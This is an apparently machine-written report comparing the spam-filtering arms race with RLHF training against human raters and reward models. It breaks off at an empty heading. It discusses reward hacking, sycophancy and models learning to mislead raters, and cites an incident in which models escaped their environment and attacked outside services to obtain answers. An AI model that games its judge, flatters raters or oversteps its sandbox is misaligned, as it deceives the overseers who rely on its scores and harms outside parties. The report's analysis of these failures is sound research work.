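# What the spam filtering arms race predicts about AI models optimized against human raters

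## How spam filters, search rankers and reward models judge content

Spam is unsolicited bulk email, most of it commercial or fraudulent, and a spam filter separates it from the mail people want. For more than two decades, spammers have rewritten their messages to get past filters, and filter operators have updated the filters in response. Web search has a similar history. Site owners adjust their pages to rank higher, a practice called search engine optimization, and content farms publish cheap articles in bulk to attract search traffic.

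Developers of language models now apply a comparable pressure on purpose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of people, rate highly. In this report, "the judge" means the spam filter, search ranker, human rater or software trained to imitate raters that decides whether a text passes or ranks well. In each setting, a person or a training process changes the text until the judge approves it.

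Pressure to satisfy a judge, whether a spam filter, a search ranker or a reward model, may favor surface features over quality. Surface features, such as length, layout, a confident tone or a few added words, can change without changing how good the content is. If the same pressure acts on AI models optimized against human raters, the history of spam may help predict how they will behave, but that depends a good deal on what each judge measures.

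### Spam filters

The naive Bayes filter was the most popular kind in the mid-2000s, and its arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. It starts from a collection of messages that people have already labeled as spam or legitimate. For each word, the filter compares how often the word turns up in the two piles, and the logarithm of that ratio becomes the word's weight. To judge a new message, the filter adds up the weights of its words. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, write the rule in this form:

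log odds of spam = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + sum over words of log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The first term reflects how common spam is overall. If the total exceeds a threshold, the filter blocks the message. Here are four words with invented frequencies:

| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate mail containing it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | 20% | 5% | +1.39 |
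| prize | 6% | 0.5% | +2.48 |
| meeting | 1% | 8% | −2.08 |
| attached | 2% | 10% | −1.61 |

Suppose half of all mail is spam, which makes the first term zero, and suppose the operator sets the threshold at 2.2, or odds of about nine to one. A message containing "free" and "prize" scores 3.87. That corresponds to odds of 48 to one, and the filter blocks it. If the sender adds "meeting" and "attached", the total falls to 0.18 and the message goes through, though the offer in it has not changed at all. (A full filter also adds small amounts for words that are absent, which the example ignores.)

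Real filters differ from this mainly in size. Lowd and Meek trained theirs on half a million messages that Hotmail users had volunteered to label, and it had just under 290,000 features, including some from message headers. They also trained a maximum entropy filter, which likewise uses weights and a threshold, but its training procedure looks for the weights that best separate spam from legitimate mail without modeling how each is written.

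The filter is "naive" because it treats every word as independent evidence. The programmer Paul Graham used a variant in *A Plan for Spam* that combines only the fifteen most telling words in a message. Coding Horror's *Some Plan(s) for Spam* repeats Graham's example in which "sex" alone gives a 97% probability of spam, "sexy" alone gives 99%, and the two together give 99.97%. But a message with one of those words is fairly likely to contain the other, so the second word adds less evidence than the filter counts. The filters worked well enough despite this error.

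The filter's designer also chooses what counts as a "word". *Better Bayesian Filtering* describes a later version of Graham's filter that treats "free" in a subject line and "free" in the body as different words, with spam probabilities of 98% and 65%. Again assuming that half of mail is spam, their weights on the scale of the table above are about 3.8 and 0.6.

A filter can accept a bad message, called a false approval here, or refuse a good one, called a false rejection. Research papers name these errors inconsistently. Spam papers call an accepted bad item a false negative, while studies of human raters call it a false positive. Moving the filter's threshold reduces one error but increases the other. To compare filters fairly, Lowd and Meek held false rejections at 10%, and at that setting the maximum entropy filter let through 31% fewer spam messages than naive Bayes. A 10% rate would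 be intolerable in a working mailbox, but they attribute part of it to the labels. Users mislabel messages by accident or from malice, and some disagree about what spam is, so even in email the labels are an imperfect record of what people want.

SpamAssassin, a free filter that mail administrators have run since 2001, scores each message using a set of rules. Each rule tests for some property of the message, adding points for signs of spam and subtracting them for signs of legitimate mail. The program declares the message spam if the total reaches the required score, according to SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*. The default is 5.0, which the developers call "quite aggressive" in the manual. They think it suits a single user and suggest 8.0 or 10.0 for an internet provider.

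SpamAssassin's score file lists the default points for each rule. With the program's word statistics and network lookups both switched on, a message that greets its reader as a winner gets 3.099 points, and one that mentions unclaimed money gets 2.427. A message that does both gets 5.526, enough to be marked as spam. A third rule subtracts a point from mail that has passed only through trusted servers, which would lower the total to 4.526 and let the message in. Some rules ignore the text, such as one that adds 3.335 points if the sending address is on a common blocklist. The developers fitted most of these scores with a perceptron, a simple learning algorithm, aiming for roughly one false rejection in 2,500 legitimate messages at the default threshold.

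### Search rankers and their paid raters

A spam filter judges one message at a time, but a search engine ranks pages against each other, so no fixed score guarantees a page a place at the top.

Google's overview of its *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023) describes ranking systems that sort through hundreds of billions of pages in under half a second. These systems rely on signals, which are clues that tend to go along with what a person would call relevant or reliable, such as the number of good pages that link to a page. Google says it needs signals because its systems often cannot detect exaggerated or incorrect content from the words or images alone. A signal is therefore a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what is wanted.

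An exhibit in the U.S. government's antitrust case against Google, the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), records Kim's description of the main signals. Three are fundamental: the links that point to a page, the terms in its text, and how long past users stayed on it before returning to the results. Google combines at least these three into a score for how relevant the page is to the query. A separate quality score rates how trustworthy the page is and stays largely the same across queries. One input to that score is PageRank, which measures the page's distance from a known good source. Kim said the page quality team began when content farms were paying students 50 cents an article and producing thousands of articles on each topic.

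Google also pays people to rate search results. Outside vendors employ about 16,000 quality raters, according to the 2023 overview, and all of them follow the same published guidelines. A typical job starts with a sample of a few hundred searches. For each search, raters score the pages on Page Quality, which is how well a page achieves its purpose, and Needs Met, which is how useful the result is to someone who typed that query. In a side-by-side test, a rater compares results from the current system with results from a proposed change and says which set is better and why. In 2023, according to Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing*, the company ran 719,326 quality tests and 124,942 side-by-side experiments, and launched 4,781 changes.

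Google uses these ratings to evaluate changes to its ranking system, not to set a page's rank. Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), the handbook for raters, state that no single rating can move a page up or down the results, because people could never rate every page on the open web. A site owner therefore couldn't raise a page's rank by winning over one rater.

Ratings do reach the ranker indirectly, however. According to the same handbook, they supply examples of helpful and unhelpful results, and Kim said on the call that Google fits most of its signals by regression on data that include raters' labels. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), found that Google's ranking model RankEmbed and its successor, RankEmbedBERT, rely mainly on logs of past searches and scores from human raters. So part of Google's ranker is a model trained partly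 on paid raters' judgments of pages, which makes the ranker more like the judge in RLHF than a spam filter is.

### Reward models and RLHF

RLHF starts from a language model that can already produce passable answers. Developers give it a prompt and have it generate two answers, A and B. A rater, a person paid or asked to score or compare outputs, picks the better one. Repeating this many thousands of times produces a file of prompts, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. In its plain form, the file doesn't show whether a rater chose A because its argument was sound or because it was easier to read.

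The next step turns that file into an automatic judge. A reward model is a second model, usually a large neural network too, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers fit it with a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, then

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

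If A and B have equal scores, the formula gives a 50% probability that a rater prefers A. A one-point lead for A raises this to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. For example, if three in four raters prefer A, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of three, about 1.1 points.

A reward model's score is similar to a spam filter's sum. Naive Bayes produces the log odds that a message is spam, and the gap between two rewards is the log odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other. But only gaps matter in the Bradley-Terry formula. Adding ten points to every score would change nothing, so a reward model has no natural pass mark like SpamAssassin's 5.0. It also has no list of word weights that an engineer could read, so someone has to run tests to find out whether it scores answers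 higher for length or a confident tone.

The last step trains the language model itself, which in this role is called the policy. It generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy's probabilities toward answers that score well. Left alone, the process can drift into odd text that happens to earn high scores. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Write π for the policy, π₀ for the starting model, x for a prompt and y for an answer. Training then looks for the policy that maximizes

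average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence, is the average, over prompts and the policy's own answers, of log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]. It is zero while the two models behave identically and grows as the policy puts more weight on answers that the starting model would seldom have given. The constant β sets how much that movement costs.

The policy that solves this problem exactly has a known form, and it shows how the pressure works:

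π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y) / β)

If the starting model gives two answers equally often and one scores a point higher, the trained policy gives the higher-scoring answer 2.7 times as often as the other when β is 1, and 148 times as often when β is 0.2. The formula has the same effect whether the point came from a correct reasoning step or a tidy bulleted list. Practical training only approximates this solution, but a small, consistent preference in the reward model can still become a very large one in the policy.

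### Three rewards

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that are easy to confuse when people talk about RLHF as if "scores well" meant "is good".

Developers want *correctness*, meaning that the program works or the answer is right. To establish it, researchers usually need experts without time limits, often several per item, which is too expensive at the scale of training. The best available judgment of correctness is called a gold label.

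A *human rating* is the judgment developers can collect in practice, typically from one person with a few minutes to spend. Raters working this way take shortcuts and miss subtle errors.

A reward model is trained to imitate human raters. Asking a person to rate every output during training would be too slow and expensive, so developers train the policy on the reward model's scores instead. The reward model inherits the raters' weaknesses, and it can add errors of its own where it predicts their choices poorly.

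Correctness, human approval and the reward model's score can diverge in two ways. In the first, a policy finds outputs that the reward model scores highly but people don't. Wen and colleagues cite an earlier summarization model that scored well on an automatic measure of word overlap while producing summaries people could barely read. The harm is limited because anyone who looked at such a summary would reject it. The second case is worse. If raters give credit for persuasive rhetoric, the reward model learns to give credit for it too, and a policy that exploits the reward model may then persuade people as well. The reward model's scores and human approval both rise while correctness stays the same, and nobody can tell from the ratings. Wen and colleagues tested for this outcome with paid human evaluators.

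A spam email stuffed with innocent words may get past the filter but still look like junk to its recipient at a glance. A well-made fraudulent message gets past the filter and then deceives the reader. Much of the spam literature measures the first kind of failure, while concerns about RLHF are mostly about the second, so a result about filters doesn't automatically apply to human raters.

The general principle here is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart: a measure becomes a less accurate guide to what people want once they start optimizing for it. Wen and colleagues apply the law to human approval. It doesn't predict how fast a given judge will lose accuracy, or how much of that accuracy its operators can restore by retraining it.

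### Who plays which part

The spammer corresponds to the policy, since both produce text that has to satisfy a judge. That judge is the filter for the spammer and the reward model for the policy. The person who reads the mail corresponds to the person who eventually uses the language model.

Raters fit the comparison with email less well, because nobody in email has quite their job. The nearest equivalent is a user who labels messages, as the Hotmail volunteers did, but those volunteers were judging mail sent to themselves and knew whether they wanted it. An RLHF rater often judges an answer to somebody else's question and may have no independent way of knowing whether it is right. Sometimes, though, the rater and the user are the same person. One of the reward models in Wen and colleagues' study learned from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type their own prompts and choose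 between two models' replies. Search has a closer counterpart in its paid quality raters, though their scores make up only part of what the ranker learns from.

| Role | Email | Web search | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produces the content | Sender | Site owner | Policy |
| Automatic judge | Spam filter | Search ranker | Reward model |
| Receives the content | Recipient | Searcher | End user |
| Rates examples on others' behalf | **No exact counterpart**; recipients label their own mail | Quality rater | Rater |

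## The view that optimizing against a judge rewards looking good

The case for expecting RLHF to repeat the history of spam depends on how much effort it takes to copy quality compared with supplying it. Success for a sender, a site owner or a training process depends on a judge's approval, and there is usually more than one way to get it. A site owner, for example, can research and write a useful page, or can take a thin page and add the words and links that useful pages tend to have. The second method is usually easier because the judge measures only some features of an item, and many of those take almost no effort to copy. Nobody has to intend any deception. If a process is optimized for approval and every change takes effort, it will settle on whichever method takes the least.

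### The spammer's cheapest change

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, turned the argument into a game between a filter, Classifier, and a spammer, Adversary. In their experiments, Classifier earned 1 point for a correct decision and lost 1 for letting spam through. It lost 10, 100 or 1,000 for blocking a real message, because missing one is much worse than seeing another advertisement. Adversary gains only when spam gets through. It loses points for every feature it changes, and it can change only its own messages.

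When the filter would block a message, Adversary looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the score down to the threshold, which Dalvi and colleagues call the minimum cost camouflage. If it costs less than getting through is worth, Adversary sends the camouflaged version. Otherwise it sends the original message. Finding the lowest-cost set exactly is hard in general, but when every added word costs the same, the spammer can add words in order, starting with the most innocent.

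In an example with invented numbers, a spam message scores 3 points above the threshold, and getting it through is worth 5 to the spammer. Adding an innocent word lowers the score by 0.3 but reduces the value to the spammer by 0.1, mostly because padding makes the pitch harder to read.

| Change | Effect on score | Cost | Gain after cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add ten innocent words | −3 | 1 | 4 |
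| Remove the sales link | −3 | 8 | −3 |
| Add sixty innocent words, after the filter cuts their weight to 0.05 | −3 | 6 | −1 |

The spammer adds the ten words. Removing the link would get the message past the filter just as well, but the link is the reason for sending it. Once the operator cuts the weight of the innocent words, the spammer needs sixty of them, and the attack is no longer worthwhile. Any weight below 0.06 would have stopped it. But a legitimate message with ten of those words also scores 2.5 points closer to spam now, and some messages like it will end up in the spam folder.

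Retraining the filter on recent mail doesn't solve this problem, because it also changes what spammers send next. Researchers had built learners for concept drift, where the content changes over time, as when a new product appears and people start writing about it. But Dalvi and colleagues point out that those learners don't allow the change to depend on the classifier itself. In the example, the spammer picked those ten words because of the weights the filter gave them. When retraining changes the weights, a different set of words becomes the easiest way past the filter.

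In their simulation of a repeated game, the spammer adds the words that look most innocent. Those words become common in spam, so the retrained filter no longer scores them as innocent. The spammer then drops them, the next filter scores them as innocent again, and the spammer goes back to using them. The filter's weights swing back and forth, and the two players never reach an equilibrium.

Dalvi and colleagues designed a filter that accounts for the camouflage. For each incoming message, it estimates which spam messages a cost-minimizing spammer would have turned into this one, and it counts their probability as evidence of spam. On one set of test mail, the ordinary filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages. Adding words got all 481 past it, and the new filter reduced that number to 93. But Dalvi and colleagues gave the new filter exact knowledge of the spammer's costs and methods, which a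 real operator has to guess.

In the main version of this game, each player adapts only once. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) works out the outcome of a similar game when both sides adapt fully, so that neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. The defender must choose at random among a few rules, each of which sets a threshold on how much the attacker would gain from an item, regardless of the item's other features. Even against the defender's best strategy, the attacker imitates normal behavior only within the range of attacks that gain it the most.

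RLHF has a version of the drift problem. A reward model may predict raters' choices very well on a sample of old answers, but training then moves the policy toward whatever that model scores highly. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, the reward model also has to be reliable in the parts of the output space that optimization "will actively seek out". Raters may have labeled very little in those parts.

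### When a score can reward real quality

In Dalvi and colleagues' game, a spam message remains spam whatever the spammer does to it, so every change counts as camouflage. This is reasonable for fraud, but for anything that could improve, it rules out real improvement by assumption. A site owner, for example, might respond to a ranking by writing a better page. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) criticize earlier work for tending to treat all strategic effort as undesirable. In their model, a scoring rule can produce either improvement or gaming, and they give the exact condition for each.

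An agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions, each of which raises one or more features. The evaluator sees the features but not the effort, and combines the features into a score, which is all the agent cares about. The scoring rule must be monotone, meaning that raising a feature never lowers the score and there is always at least one feature that would increase the score if raised.

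Kleinberg and Raghavan give the example of a student with a test and homework to complete. Studying raises both scores, cheating raises only the test score, and copying answers from the internet raises only the homework score. Suppose one unit of effort adds 2 points to each score if spent studying, 3 points to the test if spent cheating, or 3 points to the homework if spent copying. On either piece of work alone, dishonesty earns the student more points than the same effort spent studying.

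But the student needs both scores. Matching one unit of studying would take two-thirds of a unit of cheating and two-thirds of a unit of copying, or 4/3 units in total. If the test and the homework each count for half the grade, a unit of studying adds 2 points to the grade, while a unit of cheating or copying adds 1.5, so the student studies. If the test counts for more than two-thirds of the grade, cheating is again the best use of effort.

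Now suppose cheating and copying each add 5 points per unit. Two-fifths of a unit of each then raises the scores as much as a full unit of studying, which leaves a fifth of a unit to raise them further. No choice of weights or more complicated monotone rule can get this student to study.

For the general case, Kleinberg and Raghavan define an action's *substitutability*. This is the least total effort, spread over any mix of actions, that raises every feature at least as much as one unit of the desired action does:

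κ = minimum of (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₘ), such that the mix y matches or exceeds the desired action's contribution to every feature

κ can't be more than 1, because the desired action always matches itself. If κ is below 1, an agent that maximizes its score will put no effort into the desired action under any monotone rule. If κ equals 1, some weighted sum of the features will lead the agent to put its whole budget into that action.

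The view that judges reward looking good is therefore false when no mix of tricks can match real quality on every measure with less effort. It isn't enough for a skeptic of RLHF to show that each feature is easy to fake on its own. Kleinberg and Raghavan imagine a review site that ranks restaurants on both their ratings and their number of visitors. An owner can pay for good reviews or pay people to check in, but better food raises both numbers, and if the ranking balances the two, better food may be the cheaper choice.

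Where κ is below 1, a cleverer formula applied to the same features won't help, so the operator has to measure something else or make the tricks take more effort. Keeping the rule secret is a weak defense because, as Kleinberg and Raghavan note, people can learn about a rule by watching its decisions. Their theorem doesn't cover rules that subtract points as a feature grows, such as a length penalty, so those remain an option for developers. It also assumes that the evaluator knows how effort turns into features. A teacher may have a fair idea of how easy it is to cheat on a test, but the developers of a reward model usually have to discover the tricks as they appear.

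### The same argument about AI models

Few writers directly compare RLHF with spam or search optimization. The view comes from several literatures that developed mostly separately, and the connection between them is easiest to see in Kleinberg and Raghavan's work. They trace computer science research on strategic behavior to games such as the one about spam, and list search rankings among the places where people worry about gaming. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) extends their model to language models. As in the original, no monotone reward can elicit certain outputs, and outputs that combine many desirable characteristics are especially difficult. Combining the answers of several copies of a model can sometimes produce such outputs. However, the reward in this version represents the prompt that a designer gives each copy,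 so the result is only indirectly relevant to training with human ratings.

A policy trained with RLHF has no money to lose, but the KL penalty can take the place of a spammer's costs in the cost argument. The RLHF training objective has the same form as Adversary's, a reward minus a penalty for change. In RLHF, that is the KL penalty, weighted by β. It is small when the policy moves toward a kind of answer that the starting model already gives fairly often, and large when the starting model almost never gives that kind of answer.

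Suppose the starting model answers a hard question correctly 0.1% of the time and uses a bulleted layout 25% of the time, with no connection between the two. Suppose also that the reward model adds one point for the layout and one for being right. With β at 0.2, the formula for the ideal trained policy raises the share of bulleted answers from 25% to 98% and the share of correct answers from 0.1% to about 13%. Training makes the model far more accurate, but most of its answers are now well organized and wrong. This example is generous because the reward model can distinguish correct answers from wrong ones and gives correctness as many points as layout. If it couldn't distinguish them, accuracy wouldn't improve at all.

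Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the economics of incentives to reward models directly. *Reward hacking* is the usual name for getting a high score without doing what the designers wanted. In their model, an answer's quality has many parts, of which the judge measures only some, and the policy has a limited amount of effort to divide among them. The weight that the policy gives to each part is

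- for a measured part: λr + (1 − λ)w
- for an unmeasured part: (1 − λ)w

where w is how much the developers really value that part, r is how much the judge rewards it, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the judge's score drives the policy's behavior in place of the developers' own aims. Unmeasured parts always come off worst. Wang and Huang prove that the policy puts less effort into them than the developers would want, and that overall quality falls short of the best possible.

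The theorem guarantees some distortion, which could be small or very large. Suppose layout and accuracy matter equally, but the judge measures only layout and gives it a weight of 1. Suppose also that the quality of each part grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, so returns diminish. If λ is 0.5, the policy puts 80% of its effort into layout and 20% into accuracy. An even split would be best, but total quality is only about 5% below the maximum. If λ is 0.9, accuracy gets 1% of the effort, and the loss is about 23%.

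This result has a more basic limitation as a forecast. When λ is zero, the policy in Wang and Huang's model already does exactly what the developers want, so judging it can only make things worse. Real models don't start out that way, and developers use RLHF because it makes them more useful. The proof compares the trained policy with an ideal one, so it doesn't establish whether training made the answers better or worse.

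The model explains some familiar faults rather well. Wang and Huang note that formatting takes much less effort to produce than factual accuracy. They trace sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, to raters who struggle to distinguish an unwelcome correct answer from a pleasing wrong one. The reward model then gives too much weight to satisfaction, and the policy puts too much effort into supplying it. Wang and Huang compare the usual response, patching each fault as it appears, to the "whack-a-mole" of financial regulation, where firms move on to whatever the regulator isn't yet watching.

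Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, made a broader version of the argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and see which ones work. Trial and error works less well for helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, since it can search through many more strategies than people can.

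Persuasion may be easier than real help partly because feedback on it arrives sooner, a factor the spam game leaves out. Christiano also has in mind a judge who ends up sincerely convinced. The essay is mostly about society at large, though. Its examples include police forces that reduce reported crime without preventing crime, and companies that raise profits by manipulating customers. Christiano expects people to keep these problems under control "for a while" by noticing them and improving the measures, until the system becomes too complex to follow. A few good years of RLHF therefore wouldn't count against the prediction, which also makes it hard to test now.

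*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, notes that many plans for making an AI system safe use a second, "helper" system to train or check the main one. In RLHF, the helper is the reward model. The essay argues that exploiting the helper is then part of the main system's training objective, because the main system is trained to raise the score the helper gives it. The "adversary" here can be fairly stupid, such as the routine algorithm that adjusts a network's weights. The essay rates the risk of exploitation as high for RLHF and low to medium for imitation learning, which trains a model to match examples of human work and so gives it little to gain from fooling a helper.

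Their evidence that helpers have weaknesses to exploit comes mainly from image classifiers and the board game Go. They and their colleagues trained a program to beat the Go program KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. They argue that Go should have been a hard case because the whole purpose of a Go program is to resist an opponent. In 2023 they gave a 35% probability that nobody would ever make AI systems robust enough to rule out catastrophic exploitation, and a 20% probability that someone would do so before AI transforms society.

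The Go result shows that a strong system can have weaknesses that a persistent search will find, but it is much weaker evidence that optimization rewards looking good, because the moves that beat KataGo didn't have to look good to anyone. A policy that exploits a reward model in the same way might produce answers that any reader would reject at once. The essay does consider human correction during training and describes two ways it could fail. The policy may find new exploits faster than people can correct them, or it may learn to trick the people as well.

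More recently, *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) argues that "hacking" is the wrong word, because the model is correctly finding the maximum of the reward it was given, and the designers just don't like where that maximum is. Its main example is an incident in which models at OpenAI broke out of their closed environment and attacked outside services that might hold the answers to their tasks. The tasks appear to have been impossible, since files that the models needed were missing. This is the extreme case, because no amount of honest work could have succeeded, and the program that checked the answers couldn't tell a stolen one from an earned one. The paper adds that almost any language model, if asked, would have said that the attack was wrong. Nobody had connected that knowledge to the reward, so a careless setup was partly to blame.

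The essay's more basic concern is that a policy can get as many scores from the reward model as its developers are willing to compute, while the reward model learns what people want from a limited supply of human labels. Training the reward model against the policy's latest tricks reduces this imbalance, but someone still has to decide whether an ambiguous new output is a trick. The author expects this training to work in the short term and fail as optimization becomes more powerful, but acknowledges that the point of failure may be very far off.

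## The view that a judge retrained often enough can keep up

Email spam is evidence against the view that optimization eventually defeats every judge. Spam rose from about 10% of all messages in 1998 to as much as 80% in 2007, but only a small fraction of it reached anyone's inbox. By then, the researchers behind Hotmail's filters thought spam had settled at a tolerable level for users, though the people running the filters still had to fight it constantly. *The War Against Spam* (Taylor and Fingal, 2007) called Google's filtering effort "a success story of real-world machine learning".

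Optimists give three reasons why a judge can keep up. It can update faster than its opponent, disguising a bad item makes it less useful to the sender, and checking something is easier than producing it. Writers on AI alignment have made similar arguments about speed and checking.

### How much spam reaches inboxes

*VB ESA* (2026) reports a test that the testing company Virus Bulletin ran from 2 to 18 May 2026, sending live spam through a Microsoft 365 installation that had only Microsoft's basic filter. Of 25,610 spam messages, 108 (0.42%) reached the inbox. The filter also blocked 5 of 376 legitimate messages, about 1.3%, though the true rate is quite uncertain with such a small count. Virus Bulletin warns against generalizing from this one setup, and about 84% of the spam came from a single feed.

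Most dedicated filters did even better in a larger test over the same period. Răileanu and Luca (2026), in *VBSpam email security comparative review*, sent 97,781 spam messages to eleven products. Nine of them caught more than 99.3% and blocked none of the 1,177 legitimate messages. The open-source filter Rspamd caught only 68% and blocked 3.3% of the legitimate mail, so email's good record depends on which filter is used. The published scores may overstate the industry's performance, because half of the products were tested privately and Virus Bulletin doesn't release those results.

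False rejections are harder to count outside a test, because users who never open their spam folders can't report the good messages in them. Users seldom check these folders, which Taylor and Fingal treat as a sign that few good messages end up there. But Graham had pointed out in 2002 that people with good filters stop looking, which makes a lost message more dangerous.

A steady catch rate also isn't enough if the volume of spam grows. In InformationWeek's *Our Take*, Greg Olsen of the mail software company Sendmail notes that when spam doubles, the same filter lets through twice as much junk. Between 1998 and 2007, spam grew from 10% of mail to 80%, or from one spam message for every nine legitimate ones to four for every one, a 36-fold increase. A filter in 2007 had to stop about 97% of spam to leave inboxes as clean as they had been in 1998 with no filter. If spam were still 80% of mail,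 the 0.42% in the Microsoft test would leave one spam message for about every 60 legitimate ones.

### Updating faster than the opponent

Microsoft trained its first filter on the hand-labeled mail of 20 users and then didn't update it for many months. As filtering spread, spammers figured out which words to avoid and which to add. By 2007, more than 100,000 Hotmail volunteers were labeling messages each day, and Microsoft could train a new filter on over a million messages in about an hour.

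Graham was hopeful about statistical filters because they change along with the spam, whereas earlier defenses had bred resistant spam the way pesticides breed resistant bugs. In Graham's own filter, "Viagra" had a spam probability of 0.9848, and the misspelling "V1agra" had 0.9998, since hardly anyone but a spammer writes it that way (Graham, 2003, *So Far, So Good*). Such a disguise works only until the filter has been trained on a few examples.

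Hotmail's experience was more mixed. In 2003, 5% of the spam sent there hid words by writing their letters as numeric web codes. Legitimate mail rarely contains such codes, so the trick was easy to detect, and by 2004 spammers had dropped it. But over the same period, the share of spam that split words with invisible formatting tags rose from 7% to 15%. Spammers can split words in many ways, and some are hard to detect.

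Jeremy Bowers (2002), in *Spam Filtering's Last Stand*, predicted that statistical filters would stop working within a year of coming into wide use, because spammers could build such filters themselves and rewrite each message until it passed. About four years later, in *The War On Spam*, Bowers admitted, "I was still wrong", but suspected that the filters had been lucky to face weak opponents, since anyone clever enough to beat a good filter could probably earn more in a legal job.

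If Bowers is right that spammers left for better jobs, email is weak evidence about RLHF, because that can't happen to a training algorithm. A training algorithm also gets much better feedback than a spammer does. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes two attacks that show how much feedback matters. The first added random words to spam without any feedback, and only 0.04% of the altered messages were delivered. The second added a web bug to each message, an image that the mail program fetches from the sender's server, so the spammer could tell which messages got through. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, Graham-Cumming had a short list of words that could get spam past the filter. Blocking remote images ended the attack. Graham-Cumming advised operators to deny spammers feedback and to retrain regularly, which had also stopped the attacks that Lowd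 and Meek tried.

An RLHF developer can't withhold feedback from the policy, because the policy learns from the reward model's scores. Whether the judge keeps up then depends on how quickly people can label the policy's newest outputs. In 2022 this looked manageable. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, noted in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, had needed about 50,000 comparisons and 300,000 training episodes. At two minutes per episode, people could have labeled them all by hand in 10,000 hours, or about a year's work for five people. But Leike writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that reinforcement learning has since become "a much bigger deal", so this estimate may not apply to current models.

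Unlike mail operators, developers can stop their opponent. They can pause training while raters catch up, or return the policy to a version from before it learned a trick and retrain it with a corrected reward model. Developers can therefore keep the policy from getting ahead of the judge, but only if somebody notices the trick.

Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes a similar hope about AI development as a whole. The hope is that because companies have released gradually stronger models, researchers can correct mistakes as they go and don't have to get alignment right on the first try. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) adds that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. This qualification resembles the arithmetic of spam volume.

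### A disguise that spoils the sale

Spam has to produce sales as well as reach inboxes. In *Will Filters Kill Spam?*, Graham (2002) cites a spammer who charged $22,000 to mail 250 million addresses. At the low reply rate Graham mentions, 15 per million, the client gets 3,750 replies for about $6 each. If filters cut replies by 99%, the mailing is worth $220 at the same price per reply, and Graham doubted that this would cover the spammer's costs.

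Spammers also lose customers when they rewrite a message to get past the filter. Advertising a mortgage is hard without the word "mortgage". Graham predicted that spam would shrink to a line or two of neutral text and a link, and by August 2003 was receiving such messages regularly. They made up most of the 0.3% of spam that Graham's filter still missed. Graham found this encouraging because readers had to click before they saw any sales pitch, and each extra step reduces the number who reply.

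Developers of SpamBayes, an open-source filter, discussed the same prospect on their mailing list in September 2002. One message warned that spam would have to "taste like ham" (ham is slang for legitimate mail) to survive. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied in *Spamvolution* (2002), "I would welcome spam that reads more like plain old mail." He also called the contest an arms race and noted that Graham had predicted the same change.

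Bowers had imagined nearly the same message as Graham did, a bland note with a link, and thought it would be a disaster. People can delete a garish advertisement at a glance, but they have to open and read a message that looks like a colleague's comment on a proposal.

Graham's argument is better for advertising, because an advertiser has to mention the product sooner or later. Fraud is different because it works by looking like ordinary mail. Răileanu and Luca describe a short purchase-order request from what was probably a hijacked business account. The message passed the standard checks on its sender, and the harmful link was inside an attached Word document. Making this email plainer would not weaken the fraud and might well bring in more victims.

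Graham also hoped that spammers would give up once filters were good enough, but they didn't. Grooten (2010), in *VBSpam comparative review*, saw little reason to think that spam would disappear soon, and in 2026 Virus Bulletin's feeds still supplied nearly 98,000 messages in 16 days. Graham had foreseen that the few people who reply to spam might be the ones who don't bother to train a filter, and that spammers would keep mailing everyone as long as those people saw it. In 2003, Graham also wrote that software couldn't rewrite spam in innocent language because that "would take AI". Language models can now do it cheaply, though the best filters in the May 2026 test still missed far less than 1% of spam.

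This argument doesn't carry over well to RLHF. A spammer who gets past the filter faces a second test, because he still has to persuade a reader to spend money. The policy earns its reward as soon as the reward model scores the answer, so if a confident tone raises the score, training has no second test to penalize it. Customers can supply one by switching to a competitor's model, but only over faults they notice. Leike's 2022 essay gives nutritional supplements as an example of a market where buyers can't notice the faults. Most people lack the laboratory equipment to check whether a pill contains what its label promises, and the market is often full of poor products.

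### Checking work and producing it

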